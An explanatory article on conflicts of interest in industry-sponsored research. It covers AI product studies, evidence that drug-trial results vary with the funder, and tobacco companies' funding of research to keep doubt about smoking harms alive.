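# Conflicts of interest in industry-sponsored studies of AI benefits and risks

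## How a sponsor can influence a study

Much of the research on the benefits and harms of artificial intelligence comes from companies that sell it, or depends on their money, staff or data. For example, a software company might time programmers with and without its own coding assistant, or a chatbot maker might search its own records for signs of harm to users. Each company stands to gain or lose from the results, and has some control over how the study is run and who learns of its findings. Researchers in medicine and public health have studied this combination of interest and control for decades, and most of the terms used to describe it come from their work.

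A sponsor can influence a study without faking anything. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a mathematical model of industry propaganda and concluded that fraud is riskier for a company than legal methods and often less effective.

### Terms

A *conflict of interest* is a financial or professional stake that one could reasonably expect to affect a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. An economist who owns shares in an AI company and studies whether its chatbot raises wages has a conflict, even if her work is flawless. In the US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a committee writing about medicine explained that the term describes a researcher's situation and is not a judgement of the researcher, because outsiders can rarely establish someone's motives and a serious attempt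 would be intrusive.

Journals therefore ask authors to declare their ties. A *disclosable tie* is funding, employment or collaboration recent enough that the journal's rules require a declaration. The checklist attached to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers grants, free computing time or model access, past and present jobs, shares, and relatives who work for any company with an interest in language models. Authors must list all of these whether or not they think the tie mattered. The paper lists nothing from AI companies, but it does declare roughly $70 of model access, which a Swiss public grant paid for.

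The *sponsor* is whoever pays for a study or supplies the product, staff or data it needs. OpenAI was the sponsor of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. It funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A *vendor study* is one that a company runs, funds or co-writes about a product it sells. GitHub's controlled experiments on Copilot, its coding assistant, are vendor studies. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of AI in software development, describes them as methodologically rigorous but tells readers to bear the funding in mind. In an *independent study*, the funder and authors have no stake in the product, and the vendor does not control the data. A university team that takes no company money but needs the company's usage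 logs is only partly independent.

*Data control* is the power to decide who sees the raw data and which parts of it they see. A chatbot maker uses this power when it gives outside researchers a sample of conversations that excludes certain topics, and the researchers have nothing to check the sample against. *Publication control* is the power to delay, edit or stop the release of a result. A company has this power when a staff scientist needs a manager's approval before submitting a paper on the company's chatbot.

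A *randomized controlled trial* assigns people or tasks by chance to use a product or not, so that the groups are comparable. For example, a call centre could toss a coin for each employee to decide who gets an AI assistant. Comparing volunteers with everybody else would not be a randomized trial, since the volunteers may have been faster to begin with. A *confidence interval* is the range of effect sizes that the data are compatible with, usually at the 95% level. If the call centre finds a time saving of 20%, with an interval from 0 to 40%, its data are about as compatible with an assistant that saves no time as with one that saves 40%.

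*Pre-registration* means publicly recording a study's design and analysis before anyone knows the results. The maker of an AI tutor might announce in January that it will judge the tutor by exam scores in June, which makes it awkward to switch to student satisfaction in July. But *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that a technology company can try out designs in private first and then register the one most likely to give the answer it wants.

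### Seven points of influence

Lisa Bero, who studies research integrity at the University of Colorado, described a "cycle of bias" at a National Academies workshop, published as *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). In this cycle, bias can enter through a study's question, methods, conduct or publication. More specific categories are useful for AI products. Suppose the company that sells the call centre its assistant wants a good result but will not report any false numbers.

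A sponsor can influence a study by choosing its question. A study of how fast employees answer customers does not measure whether those customers have to call again the next day. Bero gives an example from nutrition, where Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. Each of those exercise studies may be sound, but together they draw attention away from the company's product.

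A sponsor can influence a study's result by choosing the comparison and the participants. Call-centre employees with an AI assistant will probably outperform employees without any tool, but the call centre may be choosing between the assistant and a cheaper search tool. If the assistant helps beginners more than veterans, a trial on new hires will show a large effect that doesn't apply to more experienced staff.

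The choice of outcome measure can also influence a study's findings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study by X (then Twitter) of notes that users write to correct misleading posts. The researchers measured sharing after a note appeared and found that it fell. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the effect on a post's total spread was much smaller. Studies of programmers raise a similar problem when they count pull requests (proposed code changes), since more proposals need not mean better software.

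During the analysis, researchers decide which outliers to drop and how strong the evidence must be before an effect counts. They can accept a benefit on weaker evidence than they demand for a harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see this pattern across several studies from Meta. Strict thresholds are good practice when a study tests many outcomes at once, but applying stricter ones to harms than to benefits is suspicious.

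The company then decides whether to publish and, finally, which results to promote. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, selective promotion is enough by itself to mislead policymakers. Honest scientists test which of two treatments works better, and they converge on the right answer. A propagandist runs no studies, but each round he sends policymakers the genuine results that happened to favour the worse treatment. The policymakers also hear from some of the scientists directly. They update their beliefs rationally on everything they receive, yet under many settings they end up nearly certain of the wrong answer. Large studies protect them because such studies seldom favour the worse treatment by chance, which leaves the propagandist few results to send.

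These points involve three mechanisms that are easy to confuse. *Selective publication* means releasing favourable results and withholding the others. *Design choice* covers every decision from the research question to the analysis, and it biases each result before the sponsor decides whether to release it. *Industrial selection* means funding researchers whose honest methods already tend to give results the sponsor likes. Releasing a company's unpublished results would correct for selective publication, since they would balance the published ones, but it would not correct for design choice, because the unpublished studies would be biased in the same direction.

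### A worked example of selective publication

Suppose an AI tool truly saves 5% of the time a task takes. The company runs 20 small tests, each with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The estimates follow a bell curve centered on 5%, with about two-thirds of them between −5% and 15%. The company publishes only results above 15%.

1. The cut-off lies one standard error above the truth: (15 − 5) / 10 = 1.
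2. The chance that a bell-curve value lands more than one standard error above its centre is 0.159. Out of 20 tests, 20 × 0.159 ≈ 3.2 clear the bar, so the company publishes about three.
3. The expected average of the results that clear the bar is the true value plus the standard error times a ratio: the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off (0.2420), divided by the area beyond it (0.1587). That gives 5 + 10 × 1.525 ≈ 20.

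Readers see about three studies that each report a saving of around 20%, four times the real saving. The company has about a 97% chance that at least one test meets the threshold.

The bias is not visible in any single paper. A published result of 20% has a confidence interval from roughly 0 to 40%, which contains the true value of 5%, so each paper reports its own uncertainty accurately. But if a careful reader pools the three published results, the combined interval runs from about 9% to 32% and excludes the true value. Pooling all 20 results would typically give an interval from about 1% to 9%.

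This method depends on small tests. If the company had put the same participants into one large trial, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points, and the chance of a result above 15% would have been around four in a million. Weatherall and colleagues likewise conclude that their propagandist, if he has his own research budget, should always split it into the smallest studies he can. With 1,000 observations of a treatment that works 55% of the time, he could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures, which would make the treatment seem never to work.

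### Industrial selection

A research field can drift towards a sponsor's view even without selective publication. Holman and Bruner (2017) showed in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that this can happen when everyone publishes all their results and the sponsor's money changes nobody's mind.

Their example is a class of heart drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Because irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, many cardiologists in the 1970s and 1980s believed these drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was wary and wanted to count deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth, Roger Winkle and other enthusiasts counted irregular heartbeats instead, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded the enthusiasts, but cancelled Winkle's contracts when he found signs of deadly side effects. Morganroth held the same views before and after he took industry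 money, but the money let him publish a great deal, and he rose to influential positions. Counting irregular heartbeats became the default method, even among researchers with no company funding. In 1989 a large randomized trial, in which several industry-funded researchers had leading roles, showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. One estimate is that they killed at least tens of thousands of people.

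To check that selection alone could do this, Holman and Bruner simulated a field of 20 researchers who cannot be corrupted.

1. Each researcher chooses between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each round they run 50 to 100 trials of whichever option they currently think better, then update their beliefs on their own results and their colleagues'.
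2. Methods differ. Each researcher's way of measuring success is a little too kind or too harsh to each option, by an amount the simulation draws at random. Some methods therefore make the drug look better than no treatment.
3. Now and then a researcher leaves. The newcomer copies the method of somebody already in the field, and the more trials a researcher runs, the likelier newcomers are to copy that method.
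4. A company funds every researcher whose method flatters the drug by more than a set margin. The money pays for extra trials each round and has no other effect.

The extra trials influence colleagues immediately and, over time, also determine whose methods the next generation learns. Even modest funding made the field clearly less likely to conclude that the drug should be withheld, and more funding reduced that likelihood further. The effect disappeared when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had no one to favour.

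Holman and Bruner then added a public funder that supports the most productive researchers. This made the field less accurate, because the company's grants had helped its preferred researchers qualify for public funding. The public funder improved accuracy only when it ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. No real company has perfect knowledge of everyone's methods, as the simulated one does, but a list of past publications would be a fair guide. An AI equivalent would be a coding-tool vendor that gives grants to academics who time short, self-contained exercises, passes over those who follow large projects for a year, and never interferes in the work it funds.

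### How common industry ties are

In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) classified the author affiliations on 58,687 papers about language technology. At least one author had a company affiliation on 27.65% of the papers. This share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Only 2.7% of the papers were written by company authors alone, so papers with a company affiliation typically had an academic one too.

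Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, instead measured company funding using the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with company funding rose from under 2% around 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. It was about 10% for 2018 to 2022 as a whole. The estimates of a third and a tenth differ mostly because affiliations omit company grants to professors and acknowledgements omit the salaries of company scientists. Authors also sometimes forget to mention funding, so the 10% is a minimum. Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with none. These figures are equally consistent with sponsors raising the standing of the researchers they fund and with sponsors choosing researchers who were already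 prominent.

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, examined about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. Academic institutions produced the most papers, and academic and company researchers wrote together significantly less often than they would have if authors had teamed up at random.

None of these figures measures bias, and a tie to a company is not evidence of it. Bosten and Kleinberg define every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but they say they do not consider a conflict a problem in itself. Many of the papers they counted concern technical methods that no product's reputation depends on. Outsiders can also check more of the field's work now. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, found that the proportion of empirical papers at five leading AI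 conferences that shared both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Researchers can detect *sponsorship bias*, a systematic difference in results or conclusions that favors the sponsor, only by comparing many studies of similar products by who paid for them, as medical researchers have done with drug trials.

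## How drug trial results differ with the funder

Medical researchers have been comparing trials by funder since the mid-1990s. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues pooled 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Each paper compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

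Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as studies with other funders to find that the product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Each figure is a *risk ratio*, the share of sponsored studies that were favourable divided by the same share among studies with other funders. If 50 out of 100 studies with other funders favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67 would draw favourable conclusions. Only four papers compared side effects, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is wide enough to allow a large difference in either direction.

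Some of the gap in conclusions comes from wording. Conclusions matched the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83). A doctor can correct for this by reading the results instead of the conclusions, but the results also differ with the funder.

Reviewers of medical evidence usually check for bias with a standard list of questions: whether a trial assigned patients at random, kept the assignments hidden in advance, followed up with every patient and reported all its outcomes. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on these points. Sponsored studies did better on *blinding*, or hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment. The checklist therefore does not explain the gap. It omits the choice of rival drug and the trials that a company leaves unpublished.

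Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said it provided "definitive evidence" that drug company funding biases results, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). But the review rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Companies and public funders do not test the same drugs, so a ratio of 1.27 could arise without any bias if companies had better drugs to test. More data of the same kind would not rule this out.

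### The same drugs under different sponsors

The economist Tamar Oostrom avoided this problem in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs. For example, Wyeth, which sold the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding. All 17 trials were randomized and double-blind.

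Her method also accounts for the size of the differences. She illustrates it with trials comparing paroxetine, another antidepressant, with a placebo. A patient "responds" if their depression score falls by at least half.

1. In trials with the manufacturer's involvement, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 31% on the placebo. The drug's advantage was 16 percentage points.
2. In trials without it, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on the placebo, an advantage of 2 points.
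3. The difference between the two advantages, 14 points, is the sponsorship effect for this pair.

The drug and the comparison are the same in both steps, so neither can account for the 14 points. Oostrom then estimated an average effect from 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, using a regression of this form:

reported efficacy = baseline for this drug in this pair + β × sponsored + controls + chance

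Here "sponsored" is 1 if the drug's manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial and 0 otherwise, and β is the sponsorship effect. A company counts as involved if it funded the trial, employed an author, or had a tie that the authors declared. Every drug has a separate baseline in every pair, so a pair contributes to β only if its trials differ in who sponsored them.

Oostrom estimates the effect of sponsorship, β, at 0.17 standard deviations, with an interval from about 0.07 to 0.27. This is about half the average advantage in her data, where drugs beat the weakest treatment in their trial by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective treatment in its trial, compared with an average of 39%.

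One objection is that companies tend to run their trials early, and a drug approved partly because of lucky early results will look worse in later trials, whoever funds them. When Oostrom kept only trials published after approval, the estimate fell only slightly, to 0.145. It fell further, to 0.10, when she gave larger trials more weight, which suggests that the effect is smaller in those trials. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate was 0.09 and not distinguishable from zero.

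The effect was larger when companies were competing. Among trials that all had industry money, it was 83% of the average advantage, compared with 39% for drug pairs that at least one trial had tested without company involvement. Oostrom points out that a rival company wants the other drug to lose, whereas a public funder has no favourite.

Of the drug research described here, this comes closest to isolating the effect of funding, but trials of the same drugs can still differ in other ways. Patients on the placebo also did better in the sponsored paroxetine trials (31% against 23%), and across the whole dataset sponsorship was associated with better results for both the sponsor's drug and the weakest treatment. The trials therefore probably differed in their patients, the care provided or how doctors scored symptoms. Oostrom checked the differences she could measure, including dose, length,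 age, sex, severity and dropout. These accounted for only 4% of the effect, although the interval runs from −38% to 45%. She had no data on patients' other illnesses or how closely staff monitored patients.

A dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy, shows how the choice of patients can affect a trial's result. In 1996 researchers without company sponsorship pooled earlier trials and concluded that the herb worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later funded a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Critics replied that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters did not recommend it for such patients. If so, the findings could both be correct, because they apply to different groups of patients.

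### Trials missing from the journals

Selective publication is easier to measure than design choice when someone has a full list of the trials, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for every approved drug. Companies must register with the FDA all the trials they intend to use in an application, specify the analysis in advance and hand over the raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

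| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found that 48 of 51 trials (94%) were positive. According to the FDA, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive.

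Eleven of the articles presented a trial as positive by treating a favourable result as the main one, although the trial had failed on the outcome its protocol specified. Nine left out the failed outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence. A reader without the protocol could not have noticed, which is one reason a checklist applied to published papers can miss this kind of bias.

Turner and colleagues measured the distortion with *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation, which allows comparison between studies that use different measures. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so publication inflated the effect by 32%. In the FDA's data, the trials that reached a journal averaged 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the increase came from leaving out the unpublished trials and roughly 0.04 from how the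 articles reported the rest.

All 12 drugs still beat the placebo once Turner and colleagues included the missing trials. Every trial had a company sponsor, so the study cannot show whether publicly funded trials would have fared better. The researchers also could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. In Oostrom's data, a drug's performance was only weakly related to whether the trial was published when the drug had no sponsor in the trial, and much more strongly related when it did. Journals were evidently willing to print disappointing results, which suggests that sponsors had not submitted them.

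Selective publication explains some of Oostrom's sponsorship effect, but how much depends on trials that nobody outside the companies has seen. Adding the 77 unpublished trials she could find reduced the effect by 20%. But she had results for only 23% of the relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If her full dataset is missing the same share of trials, and those trials resemble the unpublished ones she found, including them would reduce the effect by about 90%. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise. Her estimate makes selective publication the leading explanation in psychiatric drugs, but with a wide margin of error.

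The problem has since become smaller. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, after journals had begun to require trial registration. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of the trials that were not positive for the older drugs. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Trials had also become about three times as large, which by itself reduces how much chance can inflate a result. Most of the remaining problem came from vilazodone, for which journals published both positive trials and none of the five negative ones.

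### Results and data access in the most-cited trials

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most cited clinical trials from those years, across all of medicine. Industry alone funded 303 of them, and 279 of those (92%) reached a conclusion that favoured the sponsor's treatment. Industry funded another 106 jointly with other sources, and 85 of those (80%) reached a favourable conclusion.

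These percentages are high partly because of what the researchers counted. Trials of successful new treatments probably attract more citations than trials of failures. A conclusion also counted as favourable if the treatment was no worse than its rival in a trial designed to show that, or if it worked in only one subgroup of patients. Part of the 12-point gap may come from subject matter, because trials of COVID-19 treatments were less likely than other trials to have industry as their only funder and less likely to favour the sponsor. The study has no comparison group of trials without company funding, because such trials have no sponsor's product to favour. Siena and colleagues say their results do not necessarily prove bias.

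They found a larger difference in who could check the results. Researchers on 371 of the 600 trials said they would share their data, but outsiders could already get it for only 16. Those 16 included five of the 409 trials with industry money, and only one of the 303 funded by industry alone. In 113 of those 303, only company analysts had worked on the data. But the full protocol was available for 92% of the 303, compared with 72% of the other trials. An outsider can therefore often check whether a company changed its main outcome after the fact, which was the problem with Turner's 11 articles, but usually cannot rerun the analysis.

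### Findings that do not fit a simple funding effect

Industry-funded studies sometimes report smaller benefits than other studies do. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) pooled 49 animal studies of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, as a treatment for diseased arteries. Statins improved the animals' arteries by an average of 1.99 standard deviations in the 23 studies with only non-industry funding, 0.73 in those funded only by industry, and 0.67 in those with mixed funding.

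Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company's interests change as a drug develops. Human trials are expensive, so a company saves money if its animal studies expose a weak drug early. Once human trials are under way, the company needs favourable results to win approval and sell the drug. Sponsorship would therefore encourage caution in animal studies and optimism in human trials. Academic laboratories might also produce exaggerated effects, because striking results are easier to publish.

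The evidence for either explanation is thin. Only three of the 49 studies had purely industry funding and 12 had mixed funding, while the non-industry results varied enormously. A different statistical model reduced the non-industry figure to 1.44, still twice the industry figure. The quality of the research was poor throughout, and none of the studies reported calculating in advance how many animals it needed. Even here, industry-backed papers favoured the statin more often in their conclusions. Of the 19 with some company money, 18 did so, compared with 21 of the 28 with other funding, a difference that could be due to chance.

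Human trials of statins show that comparing industry-funded trials with all others can hide a strong bias. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, collected 192 trials that compared a statin with another statin or a different drug. They called the newer statin, or the only statin, the "test" drug. Among the 95 industry-funded trials, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times as high when its maker had paid for the trial. The interval is very wide, from 4 to 93, but even its lower end is a large effect. Yet they found no clear difference in results between the industry-funded trials as a whole and the rest.

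These findings are compatible because the companies were competing with each other. If one company's trials favour the newer statin and its rival's favour the older one, the two biases partly cancel out in the industry total. The comparison group was also uncertain, since 70 of the 192 trials disclosed no funding source and companies may have funded some of them.

Lead investigators can also have personal financial ties to industry, whoever funds the trial. IFLScience reported that in a sample of drug trials that a researcher named Ahn studied, positive results were more common when the lead investigators had such ties, but publicly funded trials were as likely to be positive as company-funded ones.

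### What the defences of industry trials explain

Oostrom found that companies test more effective drugs than other funders do, which probably explains part of the gap in the Cochrane review. Defenders of industry research argue that companies test only drugs they have good reason to believe in. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a late-stage trial will try to avoid a failure, so its trials should succeed more often than those of a university testing a drug that is unlikely to work. This selection isn't a fault, since patients benefit when companies drop weak drugs early. But it cannot explain Oostrom's own estimate, which compares results for the same drug across trials with different funders.

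She also found that companies choose weaker competitors for their drugs, which is harder to defend. Akl and Khamis (2019), in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, cite a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Placebo trials are often legitimate, and the FDA recommends one for new antidepressants alongside a trial against the standard treatment. But a placebo trial alone does not show whether a cheaper drug works better. Oostrom's estimate excludes the effect of this choice because her method holds the comparison fixed, so a sponsor's full advantage may be larger than 0.17 standard deviations.

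Another defence is that industry trials are well run. Companies have money, staff and experience that many universities lack, and the better blinding in the Cochrane review and the published protocols in Siena's sample support this view. Good management could itself produce favourable results, without any dishonesty. In Oostrom's data, trials in which fewer patients dropped out tended to find larger effects. Sponsored trials may have had slightly fewer dropouts, although that difference could be due to chance.

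Better blinding, however, should make the gap smaller. Bero and colleagues found that adequately blinded human statin trials were less likely to favour the test drug, presumably because doctors who know which patients are on the new drug can score them too generously. If sponsored trials are better blinded and still produce more favourable results, something other than poor blinding must explain the difference. The quality of a trial also does not affect whether the company publishes it. The unpublished trials that Turner examined followed international guidelines and were run by well-resourced companies, and their median size was almost the same as that of the published trials.

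By the estimates Oostrom cites, industry funds about 70% of clinical trials, and a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Without that money, many of the trials would not happen. According to Drug Discovery News, she therefore recommends requiring companies to publish all their results instead of barring them from sponsoring trials. This requirement would have made public the 22 antidepressant trials with questionable or negative results that never appeared in a journal, but a company could still test its drug against a weak competitor.

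## How tobacco companies funded research on harm

Tobacco companies paid for research on whether their product was dangerous. They only needed to keep the question open, because governments are slow to restrict a product while scientists appear to disagree about it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John W. Hill persuaded the heads of the biggest US cigarette companies in the 1950s that funding science would create doubt more effectively than avoiding it. The aim was the same in 1988, when Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists in every major region of the world to work on second-hand smoke. *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, by Bero, quotes notes from an industry meeting in London that describe the purpose as "to keep the controversy alive".

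A study too small to detect a harm is useful to a cigarette company, which can cite it as one more failure to find a link. A drug company, by contrast, wastes its money if it runs a trial too small to detect its drug's benefit.

### Reviews of passive smoking

By 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had both concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease, yet review articles continued to reach different conclusions. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 of these reviews to find out why. They scored each one for quality and recorded its topic, its year, whether it was peer-reviewed, and whether an author had ties to the tobacco industry.

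Thirty-nine of the 106 reviews (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with industry ties had written 29 of those 39. Of the 31 reviews by industry-affiliated authors, 29 (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of the 75 reviews by other authors (13%).

When Barnes and Bero considered all the factors together, only affiliation predicted a review's conclusion. The *odds ratio* for finding no harm was 88.4, with a confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide because only two reviews by affiliated authors reached a different conclusion. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, which gives an unadjusted ratio of about 94. Affiliated authors were therefore about seven times as likely to find no harm (29 of 31 reviews, compared with 10 of 75). The National Academies' *Do Sponsoring Organizations Influence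 Research?* (2023) reports that Bero later told a workshop that industry-sponsored reviews were "almost 90 times more likely" to find no harm, but that figure compares odds, not probabilities.

The study gives weaker evidence on whether a review's quality affected its conclusion. The odds ratio for quality was 1.5, but the confidence interval ran from below 0.1 to 67.5, so the data could not rule out a large effect in either direction. Barnes and Bero also could not tell whether the industry's money had changed anyone's mind. Companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm, which is called industrial selection. Either explanation would have the same effect on a policymaker who counted the reviews on each side.

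Many doubtful articles reached print through conferences. Bero describes 11 published collections of conference papers on passive smoking between 1965 and 1993. The tobacco industry sponsored six of them, and none of the 11 was peer reviewed. Of the articles in these collections, 46% agreed with the industry's position, compared with 20% of a random sample of journal articles. Only 22% disclosed their funding, compared with 60% of the journal articles. Industry representatives then cited the collections to regulators and reporters as if they were ordinary scientific literature.

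### Who chose the projects

US tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR). They said publicly that it would fund independent research on whether smoking causes lung cancer. It had a Scientific Advisory Board of respected researchers, but some projects never went before the board. From 1966, industry lawyers made many funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991, CTR spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects", and lawyers helped to choose and design them and to publicise the results.

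Ernest Pepples, the chief lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1978 memo to his chairman that the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) had begun as public relations. He added that the special projects also helped the industry find scientists and doctors who might testify for it in court or before legislators. Involving lawyers also meant that companies could claim legal privilege protected the research from disclosure in a lawsuit.

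Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) in 1988. Between 1989 and 1993, it gave $11.2 million to projects reviewed by outside scientists and $4.0 million to projects reviewed by a board of tobacco executives. Almost two-thirds of the projects the executives reviewed concerned second-hand smoke, and most of those measured people's exposure to it rather than its health effects. Low readings would support the industry's claim that exposure was too slight to matter. The industry used data from several of these projects at government hearings.

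One CIAR study concluded that good ventilation could keep indoor air clean despite moderate smoking. A congressional subcommittee found that someone had altered and fabricated data. Researchers could also produce favorable results without fraud. In a 16-city study designed to head off limits on workplace smoking, they combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which made exposure to smoke at work look low compared with exposure at home. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* presented the same data differently and found significant exposure at work. It also found that the published results never clearly disclosed how deeply R. J. Reynolds had been involved in the design.

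### Research on other causes

Seventy percent of the projects that CIAR's outside scientists reviewed dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. They included studies of carpet fumes and of whether office plants improve the air. Bero calls this *distracting research* because it draws attention away from the harm a sponsor's product does. Law firms that represented cigarette companies likewise paid for studies of genes, stress and low-protein diets as factors in diseases that doctors blamed on smoking.

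A company could use such findings to attribute childhood asthma to causes other than tobacco smoke. In the 1990s Philip Morris prepared talking points that attributed children's breathing problems to damp homes, infections, heredity and cooking with gas, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*. Damp and gas fumes do affect breathing, so each study of these causes could be sound, as with Coca-Cola's research on exercise.

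The industry also tried to change what counts as evidence. Philip Morris lobbied in Europe for rules under which officials would disregard any exposure with a *relative risk* below 2, meaning that it less than doubled the chance of a disease. A major European study published in 1998 found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%, a relative risk of 1.16. Under the proposed rule, officials would have ignored that result however certain it was. Yet small relative risks can affect many people. If 10 million non-smokers each had a 0.5% chance of lung cancer, a 16% increase would mean 8,000 more cases.

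### How the internal documents became public

Researchers know who chose these projects, and why, from the companies' files. Whistleblowers circulated some of these files in the mid-1990s. A lawsuit by the state of Minnesota and a health insurer then made many more public, and the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement between 46 states and the major companies added millions of documents.

Internal files showed much more about the tobacco industry's role in one Japanese study than the published article did. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The industry objected that some of the women he counted as non-smokers probably smoked, and it funded a study in Japan to support this objection. The resulting 1995 article named one author, an industry consultant, and acknowledged money from "several companies of the tobacco industry". The disclosure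 was accurate, but the files showed that a tobacco law firm had managed the project and a company scientist had supervised it. When a Japanese researcher from the project's original team learned of this, he checked his own copy of the data and found that the article had left out results that did not support the industry's objection, and that including them changed the conclusion.

The settlement closed CTR, CIAR and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group. The text published by the Idaho Attorney General (2018) bars companies from recreating CTR in any form and required them to keep their released documents online until June 2010. It also forbids agreements between manufacturers to suppress research on smoking and health. That clause covers only collusion. It does not require any company to study its own product, and it exempts documents under legal privilege. In 2000 Philip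 Morris started a new outside research programme with a structure similar to CIAR's. Three of the programme's six advisory board members had previous ties to CIAR.

In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents, so even this archive is incomplete. She also found that the government had not proved its charge that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* reprinted a passage in which she wrote that lawyers had told scientists what research they should and should not do. Her ruling barred US companies from re-establishing the form or function of any of the three closed bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific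 community?*.

Bero is not a neutral party, because the American Cancer Society, which joined the government's side in the case before Kessler, helped pay for her tobacco research. But her account of who controlled the projects is based largely on the companies' own correspondence, which other researchers can read.

### Disputes over later tobacco money

In 2017 Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation funded research on helping smokers quit or switch to less harmful products, a market in which the company was investing heavily. The World Health Organization refused to work with it and urged governments to do the same. Derek Yach, the foundation's first president, had helped develop the WHO's tobacco treaty. He replied that the foundation's rules kept the company out of its decisions and that smokers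 needed better ways to stop. Knowledge·Action·Change, a British group that took its grants, said the terms left it editorially independent.

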